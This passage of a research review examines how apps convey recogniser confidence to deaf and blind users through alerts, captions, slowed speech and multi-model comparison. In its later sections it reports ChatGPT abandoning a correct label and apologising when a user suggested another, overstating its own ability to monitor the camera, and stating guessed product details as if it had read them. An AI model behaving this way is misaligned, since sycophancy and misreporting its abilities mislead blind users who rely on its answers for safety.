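All ten participants reported errors, and five said that the app was not ready for everyday or long-term use. The researchers sorted the errors into four types. Six people described false alarms, such as the app reporting birdsong when a jacket or shirt rubbed against something. Four described misses, and two of them said the app had missed sirens on their way to work or school. Three described misattributions. The app also picked up background noise, such as rain or the television. The counts come from interviews and surveys, so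 they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and misses are probably the hardest to notice.

One deaf participant was in hospital, connected to a heart monitor, when the watch gave a smoke alarm alert. The participant reacted, "Wait a second, a smoke alarm?" Another got similar alerts from beeps and buzzers but could verify that there was no fire alarm.

A percentage might not have helped in the hospital, because a beeping monitor could easily get a high score as a smoke alarm. The researchers suggest that the app could require more confidence for "smoke alarm" when it recognises that the wearer is in a hospital. This makes sense to the extent that monitors make false matches more common there. Raising the threshold further would reduce false alarms but make the app miss real fire alarms.

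Other errors were harmless. The app labelled one participant's conversations with colleagues as "duck/goose", and he joked with them about looking for the goose.

Early in the study, participants generally paid attention to every alert. One would look for the source even when the label seemed wrong, because something had presumably made a noise. By the end, three had become used to the alerts and paid them less attention. Another used the app less in the last week because the false alarms were so annoying. This happened even though the app recognised only about 113 sounds a day on average, far fewer than HomeSound. One participant compared the app to "the boy that cried wolf" and worried about ignoring an alert that mattered.

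These are people's own accounts of their behaviour. The researchers used the app's logs to count the sounds it recognised, not the wearer's responses, so the size of the decline is unknown.

At the final interview, participants saw a mock-up that put "Maybe" before the most likely label and listed other possible sounds. Seven of the ten liked it. One said it showed that the system had limitations. Others doubted that it would help in practice. One expected "three wrong predictions instead of one", and another said it took too much reading. None of them had worn a watch that worked this way, so the seven favourable answers don't establish whether "Maybe" would have helped the person in the hospital or kept anyone from tuning out.

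### Would graded alerts keep people responding?

One SoundWatch participant suggested a light vibration for sounds that are nice to know about, such as a bird, and a strong one for urgent sounds, such as a large vehicle coming from behind. A watch could also use stronger vibrations for sounds identified with higher confidence. In either case, the wearer could ignore the weak alerts without learning to ignore every alert.

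As an invented example of what there is to gain, suppose a watch gives 200 smoke alarm alerts over several years, and four are real. The watch vibrates the same way for every alert. A wearer who checks every alert gets up 200 times and catches all four real alarms. A wearer who is tired of false alarms and checks only one alert in ten, at random, gets up 20 times and catches an average of 0.4 of the four.

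Now suppose the watch vibrates strongly for the 10 alerts most likely to be real, of which three are, and weakly for the other 190, of which one is. A wearer who checks only the strong alerts gets up 10 times and catches three real alarms. That is much better than the tired wearer does with one kind of vibration, but worse than checking every alert, because the wearer takes the weak vibration as a reason to ignore the fourth real alarm. Grading the vibrations therefore helps only if people would otherwise have stopped responding, and the evidence on how much false alarms discourage people from responding is mixed.

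The benefit also depends on how accurate the scores are. If the classifier gives the sounds of heart monitors and reversing lorries high scores as smoke alarms, the watch will vibrate strongly for them, and the wearer will learn to distrust strong vibrations too.

Designers also have to decide whether a stronger vibration means that a sound is more urgent or more likely. If apps differ, a strong buzz could mean "certainly a bird" or "possibly a fire". One solution is to base the strength on the probability of the sound multiplied by the harm of missing it. With the harms used earlier for setting thresholds, 50 for a smoke alarm and 0.5 for birdsong, a smoke alarm at 10% scores 5 and a bird at 95% scores about 0.5. The watch should therefore vibrate harder for the smoke alarm, and the text can show that the detection is uncertain.

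Using weaker vibrations to show lower confidence would make people miss more alerts. Five of the ten SoundWatch participants found the vibration too weak or too short even at the highest setting, and two had missed alerts because of it. Varying the rhythm may work better than varying the strength. Neither HomeSound nor SoundWatch included graded vibrations, so whether they would keep deaf users responding for longer is still untested.

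### Marking doubtful words in captions

Speech recognisers usually produce a confidence score for each word, so captions can mark the doubtful ones. Far more deaf people have taken part in tests of these captions than in tests of any display for other sounds.

Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, used videos of simulated business meetings between two people, with captions that had a word error rate of 23%, or about one error for every four words spoken. In a pilot, 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing people compared 12 caption styles, including bold, colour, italics, different sizes and leaving doubtful words out. The pilot measured both preference and comprehension and gave no significant results, according to Berke, Kafle and colleagues (2017) in *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for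 Captioning One-on-One Meetings*. Each participant saw each style in only one of 12 short passages, so the pilot could have detected only a large difference.

In the main study, 107 participants compared plain captions with captions that showed doubtful words in italics, underlined, or in bold yellow. Participants had been interested in marking doubtful words, but after seeing it, 86% ranked plain captions first. The most common complaint was that the markings were distracting when they were already trying to read and watch the speaker at once. Some preferred the style they knew from television.

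Participants also believed the marked captions were less accurate than the plain ones, although the error rates were the same. This belief could discourage people from using a useful tool. But the captions contained so many errors that the lower opinion may have been closer to the truth. Some participants said the marks made them more aware of errors.

The main study measured preferences and did not settle whether the marks improve comprehension. Shiver and Wolfe tested comprehension in *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia* (2015) and found that colouring uncertain words neither helped nor harmed it. The captions themselves helped a lot, even with error rates of 12–20%, and 85 of 95 participants would choose them over no captions.

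One reason for the lack of benefit may be that the marks are often in the wrong place. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran 90 English recordings through nine speech recognisers. They then chose the confidence threshold that worked best for each transcript, which a real app could not do without a list of the errors. Even so, 36–64% of the wrong words fell below the threshold, and only 41–55% of the words below it were wrong.

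For Whisper, a widely used recogniser, 54% of the wrong words were flagged, and 48% of the flagged words were wrong. At those rates, in a transcript with 80 wrong words, marks would fall on 43 of them and on 47 correct words. The other 37 wrong words would look trustworthy. Marks also can't show words that the recogniser left out, because a missing word has no score. The nine systems left out about 7,500 words in all.

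Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 hearing people to correct German transcripts while the audio played. A wavy red line, like a spellchecker's, marked either the roughly 4% of words with the lowest scores or a larger share, 13–21%. Participants removed 47% of the errors without marks, 48% with few marks and 45% with many, and the differences were not statistically significant.

When few words were marked, participants were much more likely to correct an error if it was marked. But the total number of errors they corrected hardly changed, so the marks seem to have drawn attention to some errors at the expense of others. The marks didn't help these participants even though they could hear the speech. A deaf reader who sees a marked word has only the context to work out what the speaker said.

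Underlining can help readers when it marks important words instead of doubtful ones. When Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth underlined captions this way, deaf and hard-of-hearing users preferred to have 5–15% of the words underlined. Thirty of them then watched lecture videos with and without the underlining, and found the underlined captions easier to follow. This may be because an underlined keyword shows readers where to look, whereas an underlined doubtful word gives them a problem they may not be able to solve.

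In a conversation, the speaker can often correct a doubtful word in the captions. *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings* describes an experiment in which small groups of hearing and deaf people shared a chat app that turned speech into messages. One version italicized and underlined doubtful words. A hearing speaker who notices such a mark knows what the word should have been and can repeat or type it. Marks may therefore be more useful to the speaker than to the reader.

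Captions differ from sound alerts in ways that could make marks more or less useful. Words arrive several times a second, so readers have little time to notice a mark before the next word appears, whereas a watch may go minutes without an alert. On the other hand, a sentence provides much more context than a lone "doorbell". The clearest lesson from captions is that asking people about the idea of a confidence display isn't enough, because people who liked the idea changed their minds once they saw the display. The same could happen with SoundWatch's "Maybe", because the seven people who liked it had only seen a mock-up.

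### Asking deaf users to correct or train the recogniser

The SoundWatch researchers also showed participants a mock-up with an "inaccurate" button. After pressing it, the wearer could choose one of two other likely labels or enter the right one. Nine of the ten participants approved, and one found teaming up with the device "very empowering". Another said they would give up by the second day if the app needed more than two or three corrections an hour. A third suggested sending recordings to other people who could identify them, which would help when the wearer could not hear the sound.

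Do, Dang and colleagues (2023) built a working version, *AdaptiveSound*, for Android phones. The user gives a label a thumbs up or thumbs down, corrects it if necessary, and rates their own certainty from 1 to 5. This rating determines how much the app learns from the answer. In experiments, about 100 pieces of feedback raised accuracy to 94% across 22 kinds of sound, compared with 86% for ProtoSound and 79% for SoundWatch.

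Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people then used the app for about six hours a day over three days. They called the feedback effortless, and valued the certainty rating when they did not know which sound had occurred. On average, they gave feedback 82 times on the first day and 45 times on the third. That is still about seven times an hour, well above the limit that the SoundWatch participant named. Do and colleagues link the decline to the model's improvement, but fatigue could also have contributed.

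The benefit depends on whether the corrections are right. A deaf user notices an error mainly when the label doesn't fit the situation. A user in a bedroom will give "microwave" a thumbs down. But if the kitchen fan is running and the app reports "microwave", a user in another room may well give it a thumbs up, and the app will become more likely to repeat the mistake. The certainty rating protects against this only if people know when they are guessing. In Hong and Kacorri's study, blind participants were almost as certain about the wrong labels they accepted as about the right ones.

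Goodman and colleagues had twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people each spend a two-hour session training a recogniser for five sounds in their home, plus background noise. Participants could see every recording as a waveform, which shows loudness over time, and as a spectrogram. A three-dimensional map placed similar one-second clips close together, so a clip with a cough in it might appear far from the others with the same label. On average, participants rated the usefulness of the waveforms 6.7 out of 7, the map 6.3 and the spectrograms 5.1. They removed about nine of every 46 clips before training.

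The map also revealed problems that users could not fix by removing clips. One participant had recorded a garage door from too far away, and its clips stayed mixed with the background noise, so he eventually gave up on that sound. Another saw that the shower and the tap overlapped and considered merging them as "water running", the kind of vaguer label that researchers have proposed for uncertain sounds.

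During testing, participants made the sounds themselves and watched a bar and a percentage for each class. This largely makes up for not hearing the sounds, because a person who has just knocked on a door knows the right answer. The method doesn't work for sirens or a neighbour's drill, so it can't show how the recogniser classifies most unfamiliar sounds.

One participant, who wears hearing aids, "really liked" the percentages. He would take 100% to mean that he might have heard the sound, but at 75% he would think he might not have and look into it. This is the clearest account in these studies of someone using a displayed score to judge a sound label, though his approach depends on having some hearing to compare with the score.

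By the end, all twelve felt confident that they could train a recogniser, but seven rated their understanding of how to improve one lower than before. None had the time or energy to train a second version. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the participants' satisfaction with their recognisers is the only result.

The sound alerts built into phones require much less of the user. By early 2025, according to Goodman and colleagues, Android users could add their own sounds through a short recording process like the iPhone's. Five of the twelve participants had used their phone's sound alerts, but no more than about twice a month, because the alerts covered too few sounds and were often wrong. The SoundWatch study suggests why the alerts made errors. Its researchers had replaced the app's original recogniser with Google's, which was right on 84% of 540 recordings from homes, offices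 and outdoor places, compared with 80% for Apple's. Google's was the best recogniser they had compared, but it still mistook the sound of jackets for birds and a heart monitor for a smoke alarm.

Only one of the twelve had tried adding a sound to a phone. His iPhone sent him an alert for a knock at the door when his roommate was chopping food.

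## Conveying confidence in speech to people who are blind

Blind people usually hear labels from a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud, so colour, fading and heatmaps are no use to them. A designer can instead convey doubt by adding words or sounds, or by changing how the voice says the existing words. Speech delivers one word at a time, so additions take time to hear, whereas a deaf person reading a caption can ignore underlining and read on.

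A warning can take longer to hear than the label itself. At 200 words a minute, about the default speed of synthesised speech, the caption "a cat sitting on a counter next to a window" takes 3 seconds. Putting "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's" before the caption delays it by 3.3 seconds. "Probably" would add only 0.3 seconds, but it is easier to miss.

### What made people doubt a wrong caption

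MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, tested whether such warnings change what people believe. They first watched six blind people read 14 tweets whose pictures Microsoft's software had captioned. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that a computer had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that phrases such as "I'm 98% sure" showed how confident the software was.

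Participants still explained away the mistakes. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong those who said that "our best days are behind us". The caption described the picture, with little confidence, as a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but it actually showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder must be an old man, and said she would probably have retweeted the picture. She had rated her trust in captions at 50% and said she normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them.

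Another tweet was a question about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption, which also began with a warning that the software was not confident, described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the tennis player might be gay. Participants did notice the warnings. One found them funny, and another called them the least useful information he had heard, because everyone knows that a computer can be wrong.

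The team then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Each person read ten tweets with captions in one of four styles:

| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" |
| Words | "I'm really confident that's…" | A warning of "a small chance I could be wrong" before the caption |

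Stressing the chance of error lowered people's trust in the four captions that did not fit their tweets. They rated their trust at 1.8 out of 3, compared with 2.0 among people whose captions stressed the chance of being right. They also rated these captions less helpful for understanding the picture, at 3.4 out of 5 compared with 3.8. When a caption fitted its tweet, the wording made no difference to trust. Whether the warning used a number or words made no significant difference.

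A likely explanation is that "I'm wrong" reminds listeners that the caption could be wrong, which they would not otherwise consider, and an odd caption then gives them a reason to take that possibility seriously. If so, the wording will do little to help listeners catch a mistake that fits the situation, such as hearing "canned peaches" when they expect peaches.

The effect was small, and the experiment measured ratings, not what people did with the captions. All four mismatched captions were at least partly wrong, so the results can't show whether the same wording would lead people to reject a surprising but correct caption.

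Trust hardly varied with the level of confidence, averaging 2.0 for captions with high confidence and 1.96 for those with low confidence. This was partly fortunate, because the scores were sometimes badly wrong. For example, the software was 98% confident that a photo of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse. For scores this high, the wording meant to stress the chance of error was "There's no way I'm wrong about this", which didn't warn users that the caption might be wrong.

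### Slowing the voice when the software is unsure

Changing the voice takes less time than adding a sentence. Researchers have tested this for dictation, where software turns a spoken message into text and reads it back so that the user can check it. Marking doubtful words on a screen has not worked well either. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008), underlining doubtful words in red did not help people find errors faster or more accurately overall. Kuhn and colleagues got a similar result with much newer recognisers, and their participants did not find the marks helpful.

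Speech recognition errors are hard to catch by ear. Hong and Findlater (2018) found in *Identifying Speech Input Errors Through Audio-Only Interaction* that listeners missed more than half of the recogniser's errors. Listeners did worse when the speech played at 300 words a minute, and playing it twice did not help, but short pauses between words did. In an experiment described in Hong's *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users’ Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition* (2021), pauses of 0.15 seconds reduced missed multi-word errors by a third.

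Blind people have far more practice with synthesised speech than sighted people, but this may not help them much in detecting speech recognition errors. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024) cites an experiment in which blind people identified 42% of errors and sighted people 38%, a difference that was not significant.

Nowrin and Vertanen's own idea was to slow the voice only when the recogniser was unsure. They recruited 48 people online. Each read 40 short sentences aloud, heard once what Google's recogniser had made of each sentence, and said whether it was right. The recogniser made about 15 errors for every 100 words. Every participant tried four kinds of playback:

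| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when the recogniser was unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| A one-second beep first when the recogniser was unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences gave the highest accuracy, 85%, and added 7% to the time. The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between this method and slowing everything. The difference from the 80% at normal speed could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that slowing doubtful sentences is better than keeping the voice at normal speed.

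It is also unclear how the slow voice affected people's judgments. In a pilot, the team had chosen a threshold that caught 85% of the sentences with an error and wrongly flagged 25% of those without one. A listener who ignored the words and called every slow sentence wrong and every fast one right would therefore be correct between 75% and 85% of the time, whatever the share of sentences with errors. Some participants may have done this, but the beep gave them the same information, and they were right only 79% of the time with it.

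Listeners may also know that a sentence contains an error but be unable to locate it. Across all four kinds of playback, participants located 49% of the errors. They found 62% of the missing words but only 2% of the words the recogniser had added.

All 48 participants were sighted and, more importantly, knew what they had said, so they could compare the playback with their memory. A blind person who hears "Coca-Cola" spoken slowly has nothing to compare it with. The slow speech could still prompt them to check the can. Reading the ten-word cat caption at 140 words a minute adds 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.3 for the spoken warning. No study described here has tested slow speech with object labels.

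### Why one number does not fit a description

Many apps for blind people now use vision-language models, which can answer a question about a photo with a paragraph instead of a label. A model that does not recognise a rice cooker can fluently describe it as a kettle with a spout.

Some of these claims come from general knowledge rather than the photo. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), eight blind and low-vision people used ChatGPT's live video mode, in which a person points a phone camera at something and talks about it. When one participant asked about the calories in a carton of juice, ChatGPT said it typically had around 150 to 170 per serving. None of the three cartons in the test had more than 100.

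A confidence score for a whole description is hard to interpret. Suppose a description contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Reporting 36% would make a mostly accurate description sound worthless, while reporting the average of 95% would make it sound safe. The user couldn't tell from either figure whether the doubtful claim is the colour of the bottle cap or the dose.

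In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel give "6mg" misread as "8mg" as an example of such an error. They explain why developers can't simply use the model's internal confidence scores. With many commercial models, apps can't access these scores. Where the scores are available, they apply to words rather than facts. A model can assign high confidence to "the" as the next word whether or not its description of the picture is accurate.

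### Comparing answers from several models

Blind people already compare apps when they doubt an answer, and Chen and colleagues automated this comparison. Their system sends the same photo and question to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Another model breaks the nine descriptions into single facts, such as "the shirt is red", and groups the facts that concern the same thing. The system counts "red" and "crimson" as agreement, but not "red" and "orange".

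The system can present the result in three ways:

- A list gives all nine descriptions in full.
- A merged description joins the different versions with "or" and can say how many answers support each.
- A summary says where the models agree, where they disagree and what only one of them mentioned.

In one of the researchers' examples, the merged description lists the top of a coffee table as marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%). These figures are shares of nine answers, so 56% means that five of the nine were marble, not that the table has a 56% chance of being marble. The example also shows why it helps to use more than one model. All three of GPT-4o's answers were marble and all three of Claude's were glass, so repeating the question to only one of them would have shown no disagreement.

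The wording of the question can also change the answer. When asked whether some clothes matched, Gemini answered that they didn't really match. When asked whether the same clothes went well together, it answered that they were a fairly standard casual combination. The system can also vary the wording, but the researchers left this feature off in their test to avoid confusing people.

Fifteen people took part, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. All had used AI image descriptions before. The researchers chose nine pictures that models were likely to disagree about, including a medicine bottle, a washing machine dial and a map full of numbers. Each participant got a single description for three pictures, the list for three, and the merged description with the summary for the other three. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable,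 which could be a wrong claim, a guess that the picture could not confirm, or an opinion.

| What participants pointed out | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Guesses | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Sound claims, doubted by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

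Chen and colleagues report that their system helped participants identify 4.9 times as many unreliable claims. That figure is 118 divided by 24, and it includes claims that participants doubted by mistake. For wrong claims alone, the increase was ninefold.

Both ratios probably overstate the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one and so gave participants more to find. For a person who hears a single description, what matters is how many of its mistakes they catch. The counts don't show what share of the mistakes participants missed. Still, participants pointed out only seven wrong claims in 45 viewings of a single description, or about one for every six viewings, although the researchers had picked difficult pictures.

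Fourteen of the fifteen participants preferred getting several variations of a description to getting just one, and eleven ranked the summary first. The list was tiring because a screen reader reads it in order, so listeners had to remember the first description while hearing the ninth. With the summary, they didn't have to compare the descriptions themselves. Some found the merged description overwhelming, but others liked the detail. One participant, a doctoral student in neuroscience, thought it would suit graphs, where he needs specific figures.

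Participants disagreed more about how to report the level of support. Five preferred to hear which models supported each claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted no report of it, and two preferred phrases such as "well-supported", which several others found ambiguous or confusing. Naming the models takes the longest. "3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini" is about eight words when spoken, so adding a similar phrase to each of 20 claims would take roughly 48 more seconds at the default speed. One participant who liked this option admitted that "you hear it all the time".

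When participants could bring their own pictures, most chose ones where a mistake would matter, such as pictures of a medicine dose, a dishwasher's controls, a wound on a finger and a map of a tornado's path. A few minutes of comparison might well be worthwhile for these, whereas a can of soup would be quicker to identify by opening it.

### When the models agree on a mistake

Participants noticed nearly all of the unreliable claims in the list and in the merged version because the answers differed, so this method offers no protection when the answers agree but are wrong. One participant said she "feels pretty secure about" the points on which all the models agreed. Chen and colleagues did not test how people respond to errors that every model shares.

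How often the models agree on a wrong answer depends on whether they fail on the same photos. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of photos. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong on only 0.1% of photos, and an answer they agreed on would almost certainly be right.

Now suppose that 5% of photos cause all three models to make the same mistake, perhaps because glare makes a 6 look like an 8. On the remaining photos, each model errs independently 5% of the time, so each is still wrong on about 10% of all photos. All three give the same answer on about 86% of photos, and about 6% of these shared answers are wrong. This is a modest improvement on 10%, but the risk is still far too high for reading a medicine bottle.

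These percentages are invented, but it is realistic for several models to fail for the same reason. All the models receive the same photo, and none of the four that Garg and colleagues tested could fully identify the blurred can of chowder. A second photo from another angle would remove the glare for every model. Chen and colleagues list different images as a possible source of variation, but their system varies only the model, the wording and the number of attempts.

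Disagreement can also make people doubt correct claims. Participants rated the reliability of single descriptions at 5.8 out of 7, the list at 4.8, and the merged description with its summary at 3.9. Since the pictures were difficult, the lower ratings may have been more accurate. The study included no easy pictures, so it can't show whether trust would also fall when the descriptions are reliable.

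Some of the doubt was clearly misplaced. One participant marked a correct claim about Romania on the map as unreliable because only some of the models had mentioned it. The map was crowded, and the models had picked out different numbers. Another participant wanted to know about the axes of a graph and distrusted the only description that mentioned them. A system could reduce this problem by separating contradictions from omissions. Users have much more reason to check when one model gives 6mg and another gives 8mg than when only one model mentions the axes. The summary already has separate headings for disagreements and unique mentions, yet people still distrusted some unique mentions.

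Participants doubted 23 factual claims in single descriptions, 5 of which were correct. With the merged description and summary, they doubted 104, 13 of which were correct. The share of mistaken doubts fell, so these choices do not suggest that participants became suspicious of everything, although 23 claims are too few for a precise comparison.

### "Appears to be" and "usually"

Language models often add hedges such as "appears to be" or "may". These take little time to say and can mark a single claim as uncertain, unlike a score for the whole description. People also listen for them. Participants questioned 24 claims in single descriptions, five of them because of uncertain language and 13 because of a lack of detail, the most common reason.

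A description may hedge a correct claim and state an incorrect one as fact. One description said that an object "appears to be" a baseball card, then stated without qualification that the player was from the Phillies. The participant wondered why only the first part was uncertain. According to the picture's caption, the object was a baseball card, but the player was with the Padres.

A lack of hedges can mislead too. One participant considered the description of a graph about Taylor Swift's lyrics very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be" and "sounded more factual". Chen and colleagues note that this graph was among the images that produced the most factual errors. People who have learned to distrust hedged claims may also learn to trust unhedged ones, and both habits will mislead them unless the model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong.

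ChatGPT hedged differently in its live video answers. A participant held up two jars of seasoning with the ingredients out of view and asked what the ingredients were. ChatGPT listed what a chilli and lime blend "usually" contains. When asked to check the label, it replied that the oregano "should say just organic oregano" and asked the participant to read it. The words "usually" and "should" were the only signs that ChatGPT had not read the ingredients.

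This hint is easy to miss and important for anyone with an allergy. It indicates where a claim came from, which can matter more to a user than the model's confidence in it. "I can't see the ingredients, so turn the jar" would have been just as short and would have told the participant what to do. ChatGPT gave this kind of advice when another participant wanted a chocolate label read. It detected glare, suggested tilting the bar away from the light, confirmed that the view had improved and read the text.

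### Asking the app whether it is sure

In a conversation, a user can ask about a doubtful claim and hear an explanation only when they want one. This would solve the problem of listening time if the answers were reliable, but in several recorded cases they were not.

A participant in the live video study held two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, which ChatGPT named correctly. When she asked if it was sure that the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer to peppermint citrus. She asked what the label said, and it again gave peppermint citrus. When she asked where it had got "ruby grapefruit" from, it apologised for its first answer, which had been correct. She concluded that ChatGPT "has a tendency to say yes to what you say".

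Asking for the reason worked better on another occasion. ChatGPT told the same participant, who was facing a wooden door, that the elevator should be behind it. When she asked further, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts, which gave her good reason to look elsewhere. This is only one case, but "How do you know?" at least doesn't suggest an answer the way "Isn't it peppermint?" does.

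ChatGPT was also unreliable about its own abilities. Six of the eight participants asked whether it could keep describing what the camera saw, and it said it could, but it spoke only in reply to questions. One participant asked it to tell him when the main label of a spice bottle came into view. He turned the bottle all the way round, heard nothing, and guessed that ChatGPT couldn't read the label. Users can't take silence to mean that the label is out of view or that the path is clear if the system might not be monitoring the camera. Another participant dealt with this by asking "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times.

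The warm, human-sounding voice also conveyed confidence, telling people they were doing great while sending them the wrong way. One participant said that it tricks you into thinking it is human, so "you get that false sense of security". Another worried about hearing "you're almost there" just before stepping off an edge. Slowing or flattening the voice for doubtful answers might counter this effect, but participants asked for something simpler. One wanted "just yes or no", and another preferred no information to misleading information.

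In *Say It My Way*, eleven blind people used Be My AI in their everyday lives for ten days and shared 363 conversations from that time. They typed or dictated a median of 10 words per conversation and got back a median of 160, which takes 48 seconds to hear at the default speed. Responses this long leave little room for extra warnings. Several participants asked the app for less detail, and some wanted a short overview first with more on request. The app could express doubt the same way, first saying briefly that "the date is hard to read" and then giving the reasons if asked.

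Participants caught mistakes that clashed with what they knew. When the app read the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, one user "knew it couldn't be that old". Another user doubted a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and asked whether it was $69.99. The app then gave the right price, but the researchers point out that it may have agreed with the user without rechecking the picture, as ChatGPT did with the spray bottles.

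Users missed mistakes when the app's answers were difficult to check. A few participants relied on the app by default and accepted wrong answers about the complicated layouts of microwave panels and washing machine knobs. Users judged most of their conversations successful, but a user who never discovers that a setting was wrong will count that conversation as a success too. Polite feedback also hides failures. In a laboratory task, one participant told the app that its answer was helpful even though she had not found the door with it.

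### What apps tell users about doubt

The live video study took place soon after OpenAI released the feature in December 2024. At that time, when a user started the camera, the screen showed a warning against using the feature for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety. Blind users, who were the most likely to rely on the feature to find their way, were likely to miss the warning because it vanished quickly, screen readers could not read it, and ChatGPT did not speak it aloud, although it could have.

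According to its terms of service, Be My AI is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid", but almost one in ten diary conversations in *Say It My Way* included a question about where something was or which way to go. The app tended to decline to estimate distances and referred questions about medicines to professionals. These refusals depend on the kind of question, so they don't help a user decide whether the app has read a particular expiry date correctly. Users could rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down at the end, but the ratings give information about errors only to the company.

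Both studies used older versions, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But the major commercial aids still give no reliability cue for individual outputs, according to the review that Bioengineer.org described. A blind person using one in late 2026 has the general warnings, if the screen reader can reach them, and any hedges the model includes in its answer.

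## When displayed confidence improves decisions and when it misleads

Most controlled tests of whether confidence scores improve decisions come from outside assistive technology, and in most of them participants could see or read the same material as the AI model. In several of these tests, the score changed what people did without making their decisions more accurate.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 participants eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then chose between their own prediction and a model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Participants earned five cents for each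 correct final prediction and lost two cents for each wrong one.

The scores were well calibrated. When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score switched to the model's prediction much more often than people who did not. Those who saw no score switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The researchers used switching to measure trust, and by that measure the display worked, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of the final predictions.

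The participants' own accuracy explains this result. They were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence, even the lowest. People the model found hard to classify were also hard for participants. A participant who rejected a low-confidence prediction therefore replaced it with one that was slightly less likely to be right. When the model was confident, participants had usually made the same prediction already, so following it more often changed few answers.

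### Having something better to fall back on

A low score improves a decision only if the person can do better than the system on the inputs that get low scores. Suppose a share *r* of inputs get low scores. The system is right on a share *a* of these, and the person, working without it, on a share *h*. If the person takes over all of them, overall accuracy changes by

r × (h − a)

For example, suppose an app gives low confidence scores to 30% of the cans a blind person photographs, and names half of those correctly. If the person disregards the app's answers for these cans and correctly identifies 80% of them by shaking them or remembering where they were in the cupboard, overall accuracy rises by 9 percentage points (30% of the cans × a 30-point gain). If the cans all feel alike and the person guesses only 20% correctly, overall accuracy falls by 9 points.

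Researchers say a person has complementary knowledge when they can make up for the system's errors. The person only has to do better than the system on the inputs where it is weak, not overall. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants this advantage by giving them a model that ignored marital status and telling them so. This made little difference, perhaps because the weaker model was right 83% of the time in testing, compared with 84% for the full model.

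The people guessing incomes had nearly the same information as the model. Blind and deaf users often have information from touch or context that the classifier lacks, so a low confidence score could be more useful to them.

People may also fail to use the information in a score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to work out the missing panel in each of ten visual patterns. People without AI help solved 25%. Those who saw the AI's answer, which was right on six of the ten puzzles, solved between 54% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. People did best when they also saw the probability of each possible answer, but the differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant.

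The researchers then applied a simple rule to the responses of the people who had seen probabilities. The rule used the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and the participant's answer otherwise. It would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles. The researchers worked out the rule afterwards, so it might do less well with new participants, but the result suggests that people could have made better use of the probabilities.

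Participants rated the probabilities clearer than the other additions. Similarly, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed 15 people with a machine-learning background for *More Than Accuracy*, and all of them found a display with probability bars the most helpful of three for judging an object recogniser. Neither result shows that probabilities lead to better decisions.

On logic questions in words, 80 other participants answered 73% correctly with explanations written by an AI model, compared with 47% for people who saw probabilities and 49% for people who saw only the AI's answer. This advantage may not carry over to photo apps, because a blind person can't check a description's reasoning against the photo the way a reader can check an explanation against the text of a logic question.

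### A weak classifier with misleading scores

The scores in the income task were accurate and did no harm, but scores from a poor classifier can make decisions worse. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 people each labeled 192 noisy images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. For each image, participants gave a first answer, saw a classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one.

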